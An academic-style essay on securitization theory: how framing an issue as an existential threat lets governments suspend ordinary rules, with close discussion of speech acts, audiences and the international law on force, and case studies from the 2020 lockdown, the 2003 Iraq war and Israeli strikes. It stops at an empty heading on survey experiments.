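# Securitization theory and the suspension of ordinary rules when threats are framed as existential

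## What the theory claims and which rules are at stake

Securitization is the process by which an issue comes to be accepted as a threat to survival that justifies extraordinary measures, which are actions that the normal rules would forbid or delay. Securitization theory, which comes from the study of international relations, describes how this happens and what people then let their governments do about the threat. Researchers in Copenhagen developed the theory between 1989 and 1998. Baele and Thomson report in their textbook chapter *Securitization Theory* that it spread quickly from there, though much less in the United States than elsewhere.

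In the typical case, a government learns that a rival is building a weapon, or a technology that could become one. It tells its public that the country may not survive if the rival finishes, and that the usual rules cannot apply to a danger this large. Those rules might include a parliamentary vote, a suspect's right to a lawyer, or the ban in international law on attacking another state. Setting aside the ban on attack means war, so it is the hardest case for the theory and the one with the most at stake. Once enough people believe the government, will the ban stop restraining it, be reinterpreted to fit the claim, or keep working much as before?

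### The quarrel over what counts as security

For most of the Cold War, security studies focused on armies, nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union. Buzan and Hansen, in *The Evolution of International Security Studies*, trace the pressure to broaden the field to the 1970s, when the nuclear relationship between the superpowers had stabilized and economic and environmental dangers began to look like security threats too. Richard Ullman, an American political scientist, made the best-known early case for a broader definition in 1983. He counted as a threat to national security any sequence of events that threatened, "drastically and over a relatively brief span of time", to degrade the quality of life of a state's inhabitants, or that threatened to narrow significantly the choices open to its government or to private groups within it, so a drought could qualify as easily as an invasion. Ullman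 himself seems to have had second thoughts. The Carnegie Endowment (1997) named him as perhaps the most notable of several writers who had since narrowed or withdrawn such proposals. Also in 1983, the British scholar Barry Buzan published *People, States and Fear*, whose second edition sorted threats into five sectors: military, political, economic, societal and environmental.

Traditionalists objected to broadening the field of security studies. Walt (1991), in *The Renaissance of Security Studies*, defined it as "the study of the threat, use, and control of military force". He granted that poverty and AIDS deserved sustained attention. But he argued that if pollution, disease, child abuse and recessions were all security problems, the field would lose its intellectual coherence and nobody would be closer to solving them.

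Ole Wæver, Buzan's colleague at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute, thought that both camps, in arguing over which dangers to include, wrongly assumed that a danger either was or was not a security matter before anyone spoke of it, and that more security was always better. He challenged both assumptions in a 1989 working paper, *Security, the Speech Act*. He drew on the philosopher J. L. Austin, who had pointed out that some sentences do things instead of describing them. A person who says "I do" at the altar, for example, is getting married. Wæver proposed that "this is a threat to our security" works in the same way, although it looks like a description. When a head of government makes this statement, which Wæver called "a threat but also a kind of promise", it moves the issue into a category where the state customarily uses every means it has.

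The idea took shape in a divided Europe. Communist governments in the East had tied public order to the survival of their system, so they could treat a demand for reform, or even ordinary contact with Western society, as an attack on the state. Western politicians who wanted change had to pursue it without giving those governments a pretext for a crackdown. Wæver drew the slogan "less security, more politics!" from that experience in his 1995 chapter, *Securitization and Desecuritization*. He argued that something is a security problem when elites declare it to be one, and that in declaring it they claim a "special right" to use whatever means will block the danger. He supported the point with a passage from Hobbes, in which the sovereign judges both what endangers the peace and what to do about it.

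Wæver took a middle position on widening the concept of security. He did not object in principle to including economic or environmental threats, provided that they had the marks of military ones: urgency, a state claiming extraordinary means, and a danger that could stop a political community from dealing with any other question. He objected to extending the list of things to be secured from the state to the individual to the whole globe, because he saw no point at which that list would end. He was also wary of treating the environment as a security matter, because pollution has no hostile intent behind it and the word "security" evokes enemies and state-led defence.

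The full theory came in *Security* (1998), which Buzan and Wæver wrote with the Dutch scholar Jaap de Wilde. They kept Buzan's five sectors and used Wæver's speech act to answer Walt's complaint. A security issue could arise in any sector, but only if someone presented it as a matter of survival, so a form of argument would unify the field, rather than a subject such as armies. They also made a large correction to the 1995 version, in which an elite's declaration was enough to make something a security issue. They now treated the declaration as an attempt, called a securitizing move, which fails unless an audience accepts it. By then the group was already called the Copenhagen School, a name McSweeney (1996) had used as a convenient shorthand in a severe review, *Identity and security*.

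According to securitization theory, an issue becomes a security matter when someone with authority presents it as a threat to the existence of something people believe must survive. If the relevant audience accepts this, it will tolerate measures that the normal rules would forbid or delay.

In a passage that Buzan and Hansen reproduce, the founders of securitization theory judge a security argument successful if it makes "an audience tolerate violations of rules that would otherwise have to be obeyed". They also wrote, in a line quoted in Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), that invoking security "has been the key to legitimizing the use of force". But their definition refers to "the normal bounds of political procedure", a phrase that fits a parliament better than it fits relations between states. A national public can excuse its own government from a national procedure, but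 not from a duty owed to other countries, whose people may have heard the same speech and believed none of it. Whether the theory carries over to international law therefore needs a separate argument, which has to start from what the law is.

### The rules on force

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, the organization's 1945 founding treaty, prohibits states from threatening or using force in their international relations. The same ban exists in customary law, the unwritten law based on what states do and accept as binding. It has two recognized exceptions. The UN Security Council can authorize force under Chapter VII of the Charter, and a state can defend itself or help defend another under Article 51.

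Article 51 gives states a narrower right of self-defence than is commonly thought. A state may use force under it only "if an armed attack occurs", and must report what it does to the Security Council at once. The right lasts only until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. *Self-Defence as a Justification for War*, a chapter on how governments have stretched the right, therefore describes it as a short-term limitation on the ban on force. The drafters included it because middle-sized states at the founding conference in San Francisco were unwilling to give it up.

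Under the UN Charter, a state can be the victim of an illegal threat or a minor border clash and still have no right to reply with war. Article 2(4) prohibits threats as well as the use of force, but Article 51 allows self-defence only against an armed attack, a term that the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, has reserved for the gravest uses of force. A weapons programme is even further from an armed attack. In 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States, the court held that no general rule limits a state's armaments beyond the limits it has accepted. A state that builds a frightening weapon may therefore be breaking a treaty, or no rule at all.

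The Security Council has broader authority because it can act on a mere "threat to the peace". A government that fears a weapon still in development can therefore lawfully ask the Council to authorize force against it. But the votes are hard to get. A resolution needs the support of nine of the Council's fifteen members and no veto from the five permanent ones (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). This rules out force against any of the five and, in practice, against most of their close allies.

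Lawyers usually begin with the *Caroline* case when they discuss how long a state acting alone must wait before using force in self-defence. In 1837, during a rebellion in Canada, British forces in American waters seized the *Caroline*, an American steamer that had been carrying supplies to the rebels, and sent her over Niagara Falls. People died in the incident. The American Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, later wrote to the British that a state pleading self-defence must show a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The British accepted the formula but maintained that they had met it, and it became the standard test of imminence in customary law. Its origin is odd for a rule about war, because the two countries were at peace and a state that wanted a war in that period hardly needed to plead self-defence.

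The test separates anticipatory self-defence from preventive force. Anticipatory self-defence is force used against an armed attack that is imminent but has not begun, such as a strike on fuelled bombers that have been ordered to attack. Preventive force is used when no attack is imminent but a danger may arise later, such as a strike on a laboratory that might produce a weapon in five years. Politicians tend to call both "pre-emptive", which obscures the most important difference, whether an attack is imminent.

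Lawyers disagree about anticipatory self-defence. Strict readers say Article 51 of the UN Charter allows self-defence only "if an armed attack occurs". Others reply that the article calls the right "inherent", so the older customary right, including the *Caroline* test, survived the Charter. The International Court of Justice gave the second view some support in 1986 when it held that a customary right of self-defence exists alongside the Charter right and differs from it in places, but it declined to rule on attacks that had not yet happened. Preventive force has far fewer defenders. In 2004, a panel advising the UN Secretary-General accepted force against imminent attacks but said that states should take more distant threats to the Security Council.

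A claim about survival challenges this limit. *Self-Defence as a Justification for War* explains that lawyers who read the Charter by its purposes argue that its drafters did not foresee nuclear confrontation or modern terrorism and never meant it as a "suicide pact". On that view, a state need not wait for a danger to come close if it is large enough. Webster's formula concerns only how soon the attack will come and whether any other course remains, so a larger danger does not justify acting earlier. A catastrophe five years away would not meet that test, because there is plenty of time for deliberation.

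### Why a state would obey at all

No court has automatic jurisdiction over every use of force, so whether a strike counts as self-defence depends largely on how other states respond, in their own statements and in UN resolutions. Many have concluded that the UN Charter's ban on force, Article 2(4), is close to worthless. In 1970 the lawyer Thomas Franck published "Who Killed Article 2(4)?", and Louis Henkin replied a year later with "The Reports of the Death of Article 2(4) Are Greatly Exaggerated". They disagreed about whether the article still changed what governments did, not about what it said.

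A compliance theory explains why states obey international law when they do, and it names a cause, or compliance mechanism. Inside a country, police and courts are at least part of the reason people obey the law. Between countries there is no police force, and the strongest states can block the Security Council, so anyone who thinks that the law restrains states has to explain how. The main explanations fall into three families. In cost-based theories, states obey because a breach could lose them something, such as their reputation, the goodwill of trading partners or an enemy's restraint in return. In legitimacy-based theories, they obey because they regard the rule, or the way it came about, as rightful. In process-based theories, they obey because years of legal argument in ministries, courts and international bodies have built the rule into how they make decisions. A claim of mortal danger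 could affect each cause differently, and a theory that explains why states obey fishing quotas may not explain why they obey the law when a government believes that the country is about to end.

### Real, accepted, lawful

Arguments about threats to survival often confuse three questions that need separate answers. The first is whether a rival's programme endangers the country, which is a factual question for engineers and intelligence analysts. The second is whether people accept that it endangers the country's survival, which is the political question that securitization theory addresses. The third is whether an attack on the programme would be lawful, which depends on the UN Charter and customary international law.

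The threats treated as existential are often not the ones that do the most harm. Critical Legal Thinking gives the example of road accidents, which kill many more people each year than terrorists do, although only terrorism has led to mass surveillance and continued warfare. In securitization theory, an existential threat is one presented as endangering survival, whether or not it does. Critics have worried that this definition lets governments off too lightly. McSweeney warned that a policy based on perceptions alone would belong to "demagogues and paranoiacs", and insisted that claims about threats, unlike claims about identity, can be checked against the facts. He is right that they can be checked, and the theory doesn't forbid it. The same check is needed before dismissing a threat, because showing that a government has securitized a rival's programme does not prove the programme harmless.

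Whether an action is lawful is a separate question from whether the threat is real or has been securitized. Even if the programme is real, will yield a weapon able to destroy the country in four years, and parliament accepts this almost unanimously, a strike tomorrow would still fail Webster's test. But if the rival's bombers have already crossed the border, the air force may lawfully shoot them down, even if nobody has securitized the threat and the public, after years of false alarms, refuses to believe it.

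## How declaring an existential threat licenses extraordinary measures

In *Security*, Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde placed public issues on a scale from non-politicized through politicized to securitized. A non-politicized issue, such as the common cold, is one the state leaves alone and nobody debates. A politicized issue is a matter of ordinary public policy, such as seasonal flu, for which a government buys vaccines and debates who should get them first. COVID-19 became a securitized issue in much of Europe in March 2020, when governments ordered whole populations to stay at home. Britain's lockdown makes this process easy to follow because nearly all of it happened in public and within a few days.

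### From the claim to the measures

The process starts with a securitizing actor, the person or body that makes the claim. In Britain this was the prime minister, Boris Johnson, who spoke to the country on television on the evening of 23 March. Epidemiologists had been giving similar warnings for weeks, but none of them could ask the country for emergency powers. The process cannot start unless someone with that standing is willing to speak.

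The actor has to name a referent object, the thing that is in danger and has a claim to survive, and this is rarely the actor itself. Johnson's government used its official slogan to ask people to protect the National Health Service and save lives, not to save the government. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory*, an introductory text, recommends asking "Security for whom?" whenever someone declares a threat, because speakers tend to exaggerate how many people share the danger. Suicide terrorism, for instance, is often presented as a "global" threat, although it worries some people far more than others. A move fails at this point if listeners don't think that the referent object must survive by whatever means necessary. For example, a minister who demanded emergency powers to rescue an airline would be unlikely to get even a loan.

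The claim has a plot with an existential threat, a point of no return and a possible way out. Johnson warned that without a huge national effort there would come a moment when no health service in the world could cope, and he told people that they could prevent it by staying at home. He said that the health service might stop functioning, not that Britain would cease to exist. That still counts as an existential threat under the theory, because the survival at stake is that of the referent object, here the health service. The threat puts the issue ahead of all others, because if the country fails to deal with it, nothing else will matter. The point of no return rules out waiting, and the way out ties the fear to a particular measure. A speech that lacks one of these elements is likely to fail. If there is no deadline, listeners can reasonably ask for an inquiry first. Without a way out, they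 may despair but have no reason to obey, so a warning that an asteroid will hit whatever anyone does would not license any extraordinary measures.

Up to this point there is only a securitizing move, which an audience must still accept. Scholars disagree about who that audience is, but on most accounts Britain's audience accepted the move. Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act within a week, without a formal vote in the House of Commons, and polls found large majorities in favour of the lockdown. The move would have failed if MPs had rejected the bill or if the public had not taken the order seriously.

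On 26 March ministers made it an offence in England to leave home without a reasonable excuse. They used a 1984 public health law that let them act before seeking approval, and MPs did not debate and approve the regulations until May. In an ordinary year, a ban on visiting one's own mother would have taken months of argument and would probably never have passed. Extraordinary measures can still fail after an audience has agreed to them, because the government may be unable to carry them out. Wæver observed that a state invaded by a foreign army needs the military strength to resist as well as the word "security".

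In 2003, Buzan and Wæver defined securitization as a successful speech act through which a political community comes to share an understanding of something as an existential threat to a valued referent object. The act serves "to enable a call for urgent and exceptional measures to deal with the threat" (reproduced in Stritzel, *Towards a Theory of Securitization*, 2007).

That wording requires only that a call for exceptional measures become possible. The 1998 book set a similar standard. The threat has to gain enough resonance to create a platform from which a government could justify emergency measures, whether or not it takes any. This distinction matters because a government may win permission to break a rule and then not need to, either because the danger passes or because a milder step will do. If only actual rule-breaking counted, such a case would look the same as a speech that nobody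 believed. Governments also break rules in secret without anyone's permission, which is a different kind of event.

The founders did not keep to this. Stritzel quotes a line from the same book that calls the "self-based violation of rules" the security act. McDonald (2008), in *Securitisation and the Construction of Security*, notes that when Buzan and Wæver sought examples in 2003, they looked for emergency measures that governments had carried out, perhaps because measures are easier to see than acceptance. But the platform is the better criterion, because it separates what an audience has permitted from what a government then does with that permission.

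### Promises, bets and threats

Austin set out the idea of a speech act in lectures at Harvard in 1955. If a woman borrows fifty pounds from a friend and says, "I promise to pay you back on Friday," she creates an obligation that she didn't have before. It makes little sense to ask whether her sentence is true, but it can misfire, for example if she is an actress speaking her lines or if the friend doesn't hear her. Austin called the requirements for such an act to succeed its felicity conditions. An insincere promise is still a promise, so the friend can complain if she doesn't pay.

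Austin separated what people do in saying something from what they cause by saying it. A woman who says "I promise" to a friend takes on an obligation. This is an illocutionary act, and it works by convention, so anyone who knows the practice of promising can tell that it has happened. Her promise may also reassure or annoy her friend, but these are perlocutionary effects, which no convention can guarantee. Vuori (2025), in *Securitization as a context-changing speech act*, uses deterrence to illustrate the difference. A government can issue a threat by using the right words in the right setting, but no form of words can make its rival feel deterred.

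A claim that the country's survival is at stake can be an illocutionary act, which changes rights and duties by giving the government new powers that others must accept. It can also be a perlocutionary act, which frightens and persuades people. It is usually both, but one can happen without the other. A parliament whose members privately doubt the threat might approve emergency powers out of party loyalty, changing the government's rights without anyone being convinced. Or a speech might terrify the public while the legislature and the courts concede nothing. The first case counts as securitization if the term means a change in rights, and the second counts if it means persuasion. Researchers using the first definition will study speeches, statutes and resolutions, while those using the second will study opinion polls.

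The founders of securitization theory never quite chose between treating securitization as illocution and treating it as perlocution. Oren and Solomon (2014), in *WMD, WMD, WMD*, point out that the 1998 book treats the utterance itself as the act, which is illocution. But the book also describes an actor who offers an argument and an audience that becomes "convinced", and convincing people is one of Austin's examples of perlocution.

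Part of the confusion may come from using a promise as the example, since a promise binds the speaker whether or not the listener agrees. A securitizing move is more like a bet, which Wæver also listed as a speech act, because it takes effect only if someone accepts it. A person who accepts the bet "I bet you ten pounds it will rain" does so without believing that it will rain. Similarly, an audience can accept a securitizing move out of loyalty, calculation or exhaustion as well as conviction. If "accept" does not mean "believe", the 1998 theory would be more coherent than its wording suggests.

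### What makes acceptance more likely

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde listed three "facilitating conditions" that help a securitizing move succeed. The speech has to follow the grammar of security, presenting a threat, a point of no return and a way out. The speaker needs authority with the audience. It also helps if the alleged threat involves things people already find alarming, such as tanks or polluted water.

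The conditions for presenting Covid-19 as an existential threat all favoured Boris Johnson in March 2020. His speech followed the plot described by securitization theory almost exactly, and as prime minister he had about as much authority as any speaker in Britain. Viewers had also seen footage of overwhelmed hospitals in northern Italy, so he did not have to explain what a failing health service would look like.

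Vuori distinguishes felicity conditions, which determine whether a speech counts as a securitizing move, from situational factors, which raise or lower its chances of success. Grammar is a felicity condition, so a health minister who says that flu will be bad this winter and recommends a vaccine hasn't made even a weak securitizing move. Authority is harder to classify, since a speaker needs some of it to make the claim and more of it to persuade the audience.

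The condition about the threat's features has caused the most trouble. Stritzel thinks it brings back the objective dangers that the theory was supposed to set aside, because it implies that tanks, for example, affect politics before anyone describes them. Wæver later rephrased the condition to cover whatever people have historically associated with danger. This makes the theory consistent again, but it leaves out more than it needs to. When hospitals are visibly filling up, some official statements become easier to believe and others become ridiculous, whatever people associate with hospitals. A theory of what people accept as a threat can include the effect of such evidence without becoming a theory of which threats are real.

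### What a failed move leaves behind

The term "securitizing move" refers to the attempt, so a move that the audience rejects still counts as one. Having a name for the attempt helps researchers compare failed moves with successful ones and find out what made the difference.

Vuori argues that even a failed securitizing move commits the speaker and changes the setting for later moves. If the audience decides that a government raised a false alarm, it may assume the government is insincere the next time. Wæver thought this risk was part of the act's meaning, because a government that invokes security stakes some of its general authority on fending off one particular challenge.

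Wæver's chief example of failure is the collapse of communist rule in Central and Eastern Europe in 1989. In earlier crises the party had sacrificed its old leader, and a new one had won back the elite's loyalty by calling for the restoration of order. The official account drew its authority from the position of the person who gave it, so its truth hardly mattered. After years of economic failure such calls stopped working, and in the final crisis nobody wanted to make one. Wæver describes the collapse as a speech-act failure. In the vocabulary of 1998, however, a call that nobody makes does not count as a securitizing move, and a researcher who looked only at speeches would find little to study. The explanation has to come from what had happened inside the elite.

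Successful securitization is just as hard to recognize. Vuori rejects changed behaviour as a test. Many people in Britain, for example, had already cut down on travel and company before the lockdown of 23 March, out of fear or because of earlier official advice, so empty streets alone could not show that they had accepted a government's right to confine them. Acceptance also varies in degree, since no political speech convinces everyone. Vuori cites a recent proposal to grade the results from overwhelming failure, through precarious, conflicted and durable success, to overwhelming success.

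### Two theories or one?

Stritzel's main objection is that the Copenhagen School treats two theories as one. He finds both on a single page of the 1998 book, where the founders tell analysts to study the social process by which people construct a shared understanding of a threat, then declare that "it is the utterance itself that is the act". In the version centred on the text, which Wæver developed from the philosophers Jacques Derrida and Judith Butler, a speech act can break with its surroundings and create the authority it needs. In the version centred on social context, the speech works because the speaker already has authority. Stritzel argues that these versions rest on different ideas of what gives words their force, and that adding facilitating conditions worsens the conflict. If certain people hold "the power to define security", as the founders write, it is no longer clear what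 the audience decides.

He prefers the version centred on context and illustrates it with organized crime in the United States, which officials came to present as a threat to the whole country between the early 1950s and the late 1960s. Prohibition had left a stock of stories about gangsters, Hollywood added images of machine guns and suits, and an older moral suspicion of New York and Chicago made the stories easy to believe. No single speech produced the change, and for much of the period the main securitizing actor, the Federal Bureau of Narcotics, worked in the background and influenced what information reached others. An analyst who looked only for a major speech by the bureau would therefore have missed most of what it did.

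Stritzel is right about the text, but his two versions are less incompatible than he claims. A registrar's authority and the law of marriage both exist before the wedding, yet it is still her words that marry the couple. Vuori makes the general point that context helps give any illocutionary act its force. The real difficulty for the Copenhagen School is that few emergencies follow a settled procedure, as a declaration of war does. In most, the procedure and the speaker's right to use it are among the things in dispute, so an analyst cannot simply look up whether the act was valid.

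McDonald accepts that speeches matter but complains that the theory's founders study little else. Television pictures of the burning World Trade Center arguably did more to shape the American sense of threat after 11 September 2001 than any speech. McDonald also draws on the French scholar Didier Bigo for the point that officials can turn an issue into a security matter without a dramatic announcement. Bigo argues that immigration became a security matter in Europe partly because police forces and border agencies took it over, using their databases and patrols. On this view, routine practice helps to create the threat and doesn't merely carry out a decision already announced.

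The objection about slow build-up is the most damaging, because the 1998 account requires a specific moment when an issue becomes a security issue. McDonald asks when that moment came in Tony Blair's case against Saddam Hussein's weapons of mass destruction. It could have been the prime minister's public description of the weapons as an imminent threat, Parliament's vote to support sending troops, or the start of the invasion in March 2003. He finds support for each answer in the Copenhagen School's own writings. The vote best fits the platform criterion, although thousands of British troops were already in the Gulf by then. The School's founders did recognize that a threat could gradually become so familiar that nobody needed to argue for it any more. They gave the example of the Netherlands, where the word "dikes" is enough to imply urgency. But this does not explain how a threat reaches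 that point, which is what McDonald wants to know.

Images are harder to fit in, as McDonald concedes. A photograph of a burning tower doesn't identify an enemy or contain a request for new powers, and people draw different conclusions from it. Pictures seem to be better understood as helping to make a later claim believable, as the Italian hospitals did for Johnson, than as securitizing moves themselves. McDonald's broader advice is more convincing. He argues that securitization is one way people come to regard something as a security matter, and that researchers should stop using the word for all of them.

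In 2005 Thierry Balzacq, one of the theory's best-known revisers, went further and argued that securitization is strategic persuasion rather than a speech act. A speaker who wants something from particular listeners chooses words, images and timing to suit their mood, their culture and the balance of power between speaker and listeners. This openly treats securitization as perlocution, the effect of speech on those who hear it. It explains why the same speech can fail one year and succeed the next, which the 1998 account does not. It explains less well the case of the sceptical parliament, which grants the powers without being persuaded of the threat.

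Oren and Solomon defend the idea of securitization as a speech act, but argue that it works through repetition rather than persuasion. In 2002 and early 2003, they argue, the Bush administration put less effort into arguing that Iraq was dangerous than into repeating the phrase "weapons of mass destruction". Lincoln Chafee, a Republican senator, complained of a "steady drumbeat of weapons of mass destruction", and the phrase became so common that it was America's word of the year for 2002. Oren and Solomon compare the public to a concert crowd that sings along. In their account, people accepted the threat by repeating the phrase, even if they had only a vague idea of what it meant and did not support an invasion. This partly explains how the phrase spread, without assuming that anyone weighed the evidence. But if saying the words counts as acceptance, it is hard to tell what would count as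 refusal, since critics who insisted that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction used the phrase too.

### Why Wæver kept the speech act

Wæver replied to his critics in *The theory act* (2015), a short article defending the theory's reliance on speech acts. According to Vuori, part of his argument concerns responsibility. A researcher who explains a declaration of emergency entirely by the social forces around it treats the minister who made it as just another link in a causal chain. Wæver wants the theory to recognise that the minister could have kept quiet and the audience could have refused, which is what he means by keeping it political. Duck of Minerva's *Securitization Forum*, a debate on an international relations blog, includes a similar argument that the theory should strip security claims of their innocent appeal and return the issues behind them to political debate.

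Wæver also argues that a full account of the context of every securitizing move would have to include the history, institutions and personal relationships of everyone involved, and would describe the situation without explaining it. Vuori adds a risk of circularity, since a researcher who already knows that a move succeeded can nearly always find something in its context that seems to explain why. Wæver prefers a small model that stays the same from case to case. It predicts nothing by itself, so researchers have to add the details of a particular country and period to derive hypotheses they can test.

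This defence works for identifying securitization. Two researchers with the same speech and the same parliamentary record can check whether a leader claimed the right to set a rule aside, and whether anyone able to grant that right did so. They might disagree about hard cases, but they would be disagreeing about the same question. The speech-act model is much weaker on causes. Researchers cannot use it to explain why Blair won his vote, or why an equally well-constructed speech would have failed in another parliament. For that they need the kinds of evidence Stritzel and Balzacq ask for, about what listeners already believed, who controlled the information and what consequences refusal would have had.

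## Who has to accept the claim

On 18 March 2003 the House of Commons backed Tony Blair's case for invading Iraq by 412 votes to 149, and two days later Britain was at war. But the Security Council would not authorize the invasion, Germany refused to join it, and in February perhaps a million people had marched through London to oppose it. All of these audiences had heard much the same claim about Saddam Hussein's weapons, so whether the claim succeeded depends on which of them had to accept it.

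In securitization theory, a claim must be accepted by its audience, the people whose acceptance the securitizing actor needs before extraordinary measures count as justified. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde made this acceptance decisive but wrote very little about who does the accepting. They defined the audience as those whom the securitizing act tries to convince, which could mean MPs, voters or the French foreign minister. In their review of the theory and its applications, *‘Securitization’ revisited*, Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka (2016) add that the founders gave no way to tell when a claim has gained enough "resonance". A researcher who studied trafficking in post-Soviet Central Asia suggested looking for a change in policy, but it is unclear how much change would be enough. Wæver has acknowledged that the concept of audience needs a better definition.

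The vagueness is partly left over from Wæver's early version, in which a declaration needed no audience. A definition that suited every kind of state would also have been hard to write. *The Audience in Securitization Theory* (Wertman and Kaunert, 2022) gives the example of Saudi Arabia in August 1990. Iraq had just invaded Kuwait, and King Fahd wanted American troops to protect his kingdom. With no parliament to persuade, he went to the religious establishment for a fatwa, a ruling in Islamic law, that would let half a million American soldiers in.

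Rita Floyd, who works on the ethics of security, proposed dropping the audience from the theory. In a 2011 article that Wertman and Kaunert quote, she called it "a normative concept in analytical disguise", meaning that it reflects how Wæver thinks security policy should work rather than how it does. Her criticism applies to leaders who act first and explain later. But she has also observed that few securitizations today consist of an executive acting purely on its own authority. Most governments use powers that some other body gave them or can take away, so it is useful to identify that body.

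### Moral and formal support

Balzacq (2005), who treats securitization as persuasion, argued that a government seeks moral support from the public and formal support from the institution that can authorize the measure. Roe (2008), in *Actor, audience(s) and emergency measures*, used this distinction to explain how Britain went to war in Iraq. He separated a stage of identification, in which people come to see something as a security matter, from a stage of mobilization, in which they agree to extraordinary measures against it. The public can help a government through identification, but Roe thinks Parliament's consent matters more because it covers the measures themselves.

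The two stages explain how many voters in 2003 could believe that Saddam had chemical weapons and still want to give the UN inspectors more time. Blair could therefore convince many people that Iraq was a threat and still fail to convince many of them that Britain should invade. *‘Securitization’ revisited* summarizes Roe's finding that Blair went to war with Parliament's formal agreement but without the moral support of public opinion.

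However, Blair did not legally need Parliament's consent, because a British prime minister can send troops abroad under the royal prerogative, an old power of the Crown. A vote against the invasion would not have made it illegal under British law, but it could have ended Blair's premiership, and he had prepared to resign if he lost.

Balzacq also wrote that states can launch a military action without the Security Council's support but not without their legislature's. This is roughly right about what governments can do in practice, although American presidents have often bombed other countries without asking Congress. As an account of international law it is backwards, because only the Council can authorize an attack on another state.

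### Which audiences matter

In 2008 Mark Salter expanded the range of audiences by distinguishing elite, technocratic, scientific and popular settings. Each has its own rules about what counts as a good argument, so a case that impresses ministers may fail with scientists. Wertman and Kaunert recount his example of Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon plan to search huge amounts of personal data for signs of terrorism. In 2003 the defence secretary, the Pentagon's research agency and a review committee supported it, but it failed when the Senate rejected it. Salter counted the Senate as the popular setting, but senators could stop the programme because they controlled its money, not because they were closer to the people. His settings help explain how a speaker has to argue, but they explain much less about whose refusal will defeat a proposal.

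Sarah Léonard and Christian Kaunert (2011) borrowed a model from the study of public policy. They argue that a government has to persuade other decision-makers that there is a problem, specialists that the proposed solution will work, and the wider political world, including the public, that the solution is tolerable. They applied this model to a 2003 British proposal to process asylum seekers in centres outside the European Union. The government failed to convince other politicians, its own asylum specialists, or the other EU governments and much of their public. Because it failed with all three groups, the case does not show whether failing to persuade just one would have been enough to stop the proposal.

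Kaunert later abandoned this approach. He and Wertman argue that such lists could be extended indefinitely, and that no leader can persuade everyone on them. They recognize only two kinds of audience, legal and political. A legal audience is a body whose consent the state's rules require. A political audience is anyone else whose support, or at least silence, the securitizing actor or the legal audience considers essential.

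Israel's decision to go to war in 1967 depended on both the Israeli cabinet and the American government. In May, Egypt moved its army into Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Israel's generals asked the cabinet, which had the legal power to start a war, to approve a pre-emptive attack. The ministers agreed that the threat was existential but would not go ahead without American support. Israeli law did not require that support; the ministers made it a condition themselves. They then had to make the case to the Americans, so the ministers, who had been the generals' audience, became a securitizing actor.

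Leaders in similar positions don't always need the same people to accept their claims. Menachem Begin destroyed Iraq's nuclear reactor in 1981 without telling the Reagan administration in advance. Ehud Olmert, who also saw a reactor as a threat to Israel's existence, attacked Syria's in 2007 only after establishing that George W. Bush did not object. Wertman and Kaunert conclude that Washington was a political audience for Olmert and not for Begin. This description is reasonable, but no one could have used it to predict what Begin would do. A researcher can look up a legal audience in a constitution, but to identify a political audience she has to find out what leaders believed, often from memoirs in which they defend their decisions.

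Wertman and Kaunert's distinction between legal and political audiences also depends on whose law is in question. They treat the United Nations as a political audience for George H. W. Bush before the 1991 Gulf War, because he could have attacked Iraq without its backing but chose to seek it. But under international law, only the Security Council could authorize the war. Wertman and Kaunert allow for this in states that treat international and domestic law as a single system, where the UN Charter might affect whose consent a government legally needs. In other states, a government can get all the consent that domestic law requires and still have no right under international law to attack.

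### The audiences for a use of force

A government that wants to attack a rival's weapons programme needs different things from different people.

| Audience | What it can grant | What its refusal can do |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinet | The decision, where the constitution leaves it to ministers | End the plan or bring down the leader |
| Armed forces | Plans, expertise and obedience | Delay the operation or force a legal review |
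| Legislature | Authorization, money and political cover | Block the war where the law requires a vote; elsewhere, cut funds or remove the government |
| Courts | A ruling that domestic law permits the measure | Stop detentions or surveillance, but rarely a war |
| Public | Votes, recruits and patience | Make a long war hard to sustain, but seldom stop a single strike |
| Allies | Bases, airspace, intelligence and troops | Make the attack harder, or impossible for a dependent state |
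| Security Council | Legal authority to use force | Leave self-defence as the only recognized legal ground |
| Other states | Acceptance of a self-defence claim | Condemn the attack, impose sanctions or arm the victim |

Approval from one audience does not replace approval from another. When audiences disagree, the outcome tends to depend on who controls something the attacker cannot do without. In March 2003 Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkish soil, so the United States gave up its planned northern front and sent the main force in from Kuwait. Germany's refusal to take part hindered the invaders even less. *To Securitize or Not to Securitize* (2024), a conference paper, attributes the British and German decisions to the personal choices of Blair and Gerhard Schröder, the German chancellor. The Bush administration had tried to persuade both men, and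 each then had to decide whether to make the same claim to his own country.

The armed forces raised doubts about the legality of the invasion rather than about how dangerous Iraq was. Admiral Sir Michael Boyce, Britain's most senior officer, wanted a clear assurance that the invasion would be lawful, and the government gave him that assurance days before the invasion began. Boyce could make Blair answer the question because Blair needed his forces, but no foreign government could have done so. International law can therefore affect a decision through a domestic audience, although an assurance from the government's own lawyers is a fairly weak test.

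Consulting more people does not necessarily make a government more cautious. After the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in June 1914, Austria-Hungary's foreign minister, Leopold Berchtold, and its chief of staff, Franz Conrad, argued that Serbia threatened the empire's existence. Wertman and Kaunert point out that only Emperor Franz Joseph could declare war, and that neither of the empire's two parliaments had authority over foreign affairs. The emperor still insisted on the agreement of the Hungarian prime minister, István Tisza, and the support of Germany. Germany promised its support on 6 July. Tisza had feared that Russia would intervene, but he agreed once he knew of the German promise and of evidence that Serbs had been involved in the murder, asking only that an ultimatum come first. Serbia rejected the ultimatum, and the empire declared war on 28 July. These conditions had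 slowed the decision but not stopped it. Russia did intervene, and the empire had collapsed by the end of 1918.

Secrecy reduces the number of audiences that have to accept the claim. Wertman and Kaunert note that leaders often avoid seeking public approval for a military operation because publicity would endanger it. Usually only ministers, commanders and perhaps one ally then have to agree. Most of these people work for the securitizing actor or depend on the same intelligence, so they are badly placed to find its mistakes. Israel did not publicly admit to the 2007 strike until 2018, so Israelis could judge the strike afterward but had no say in whether it happened.

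### What survey experiments measure

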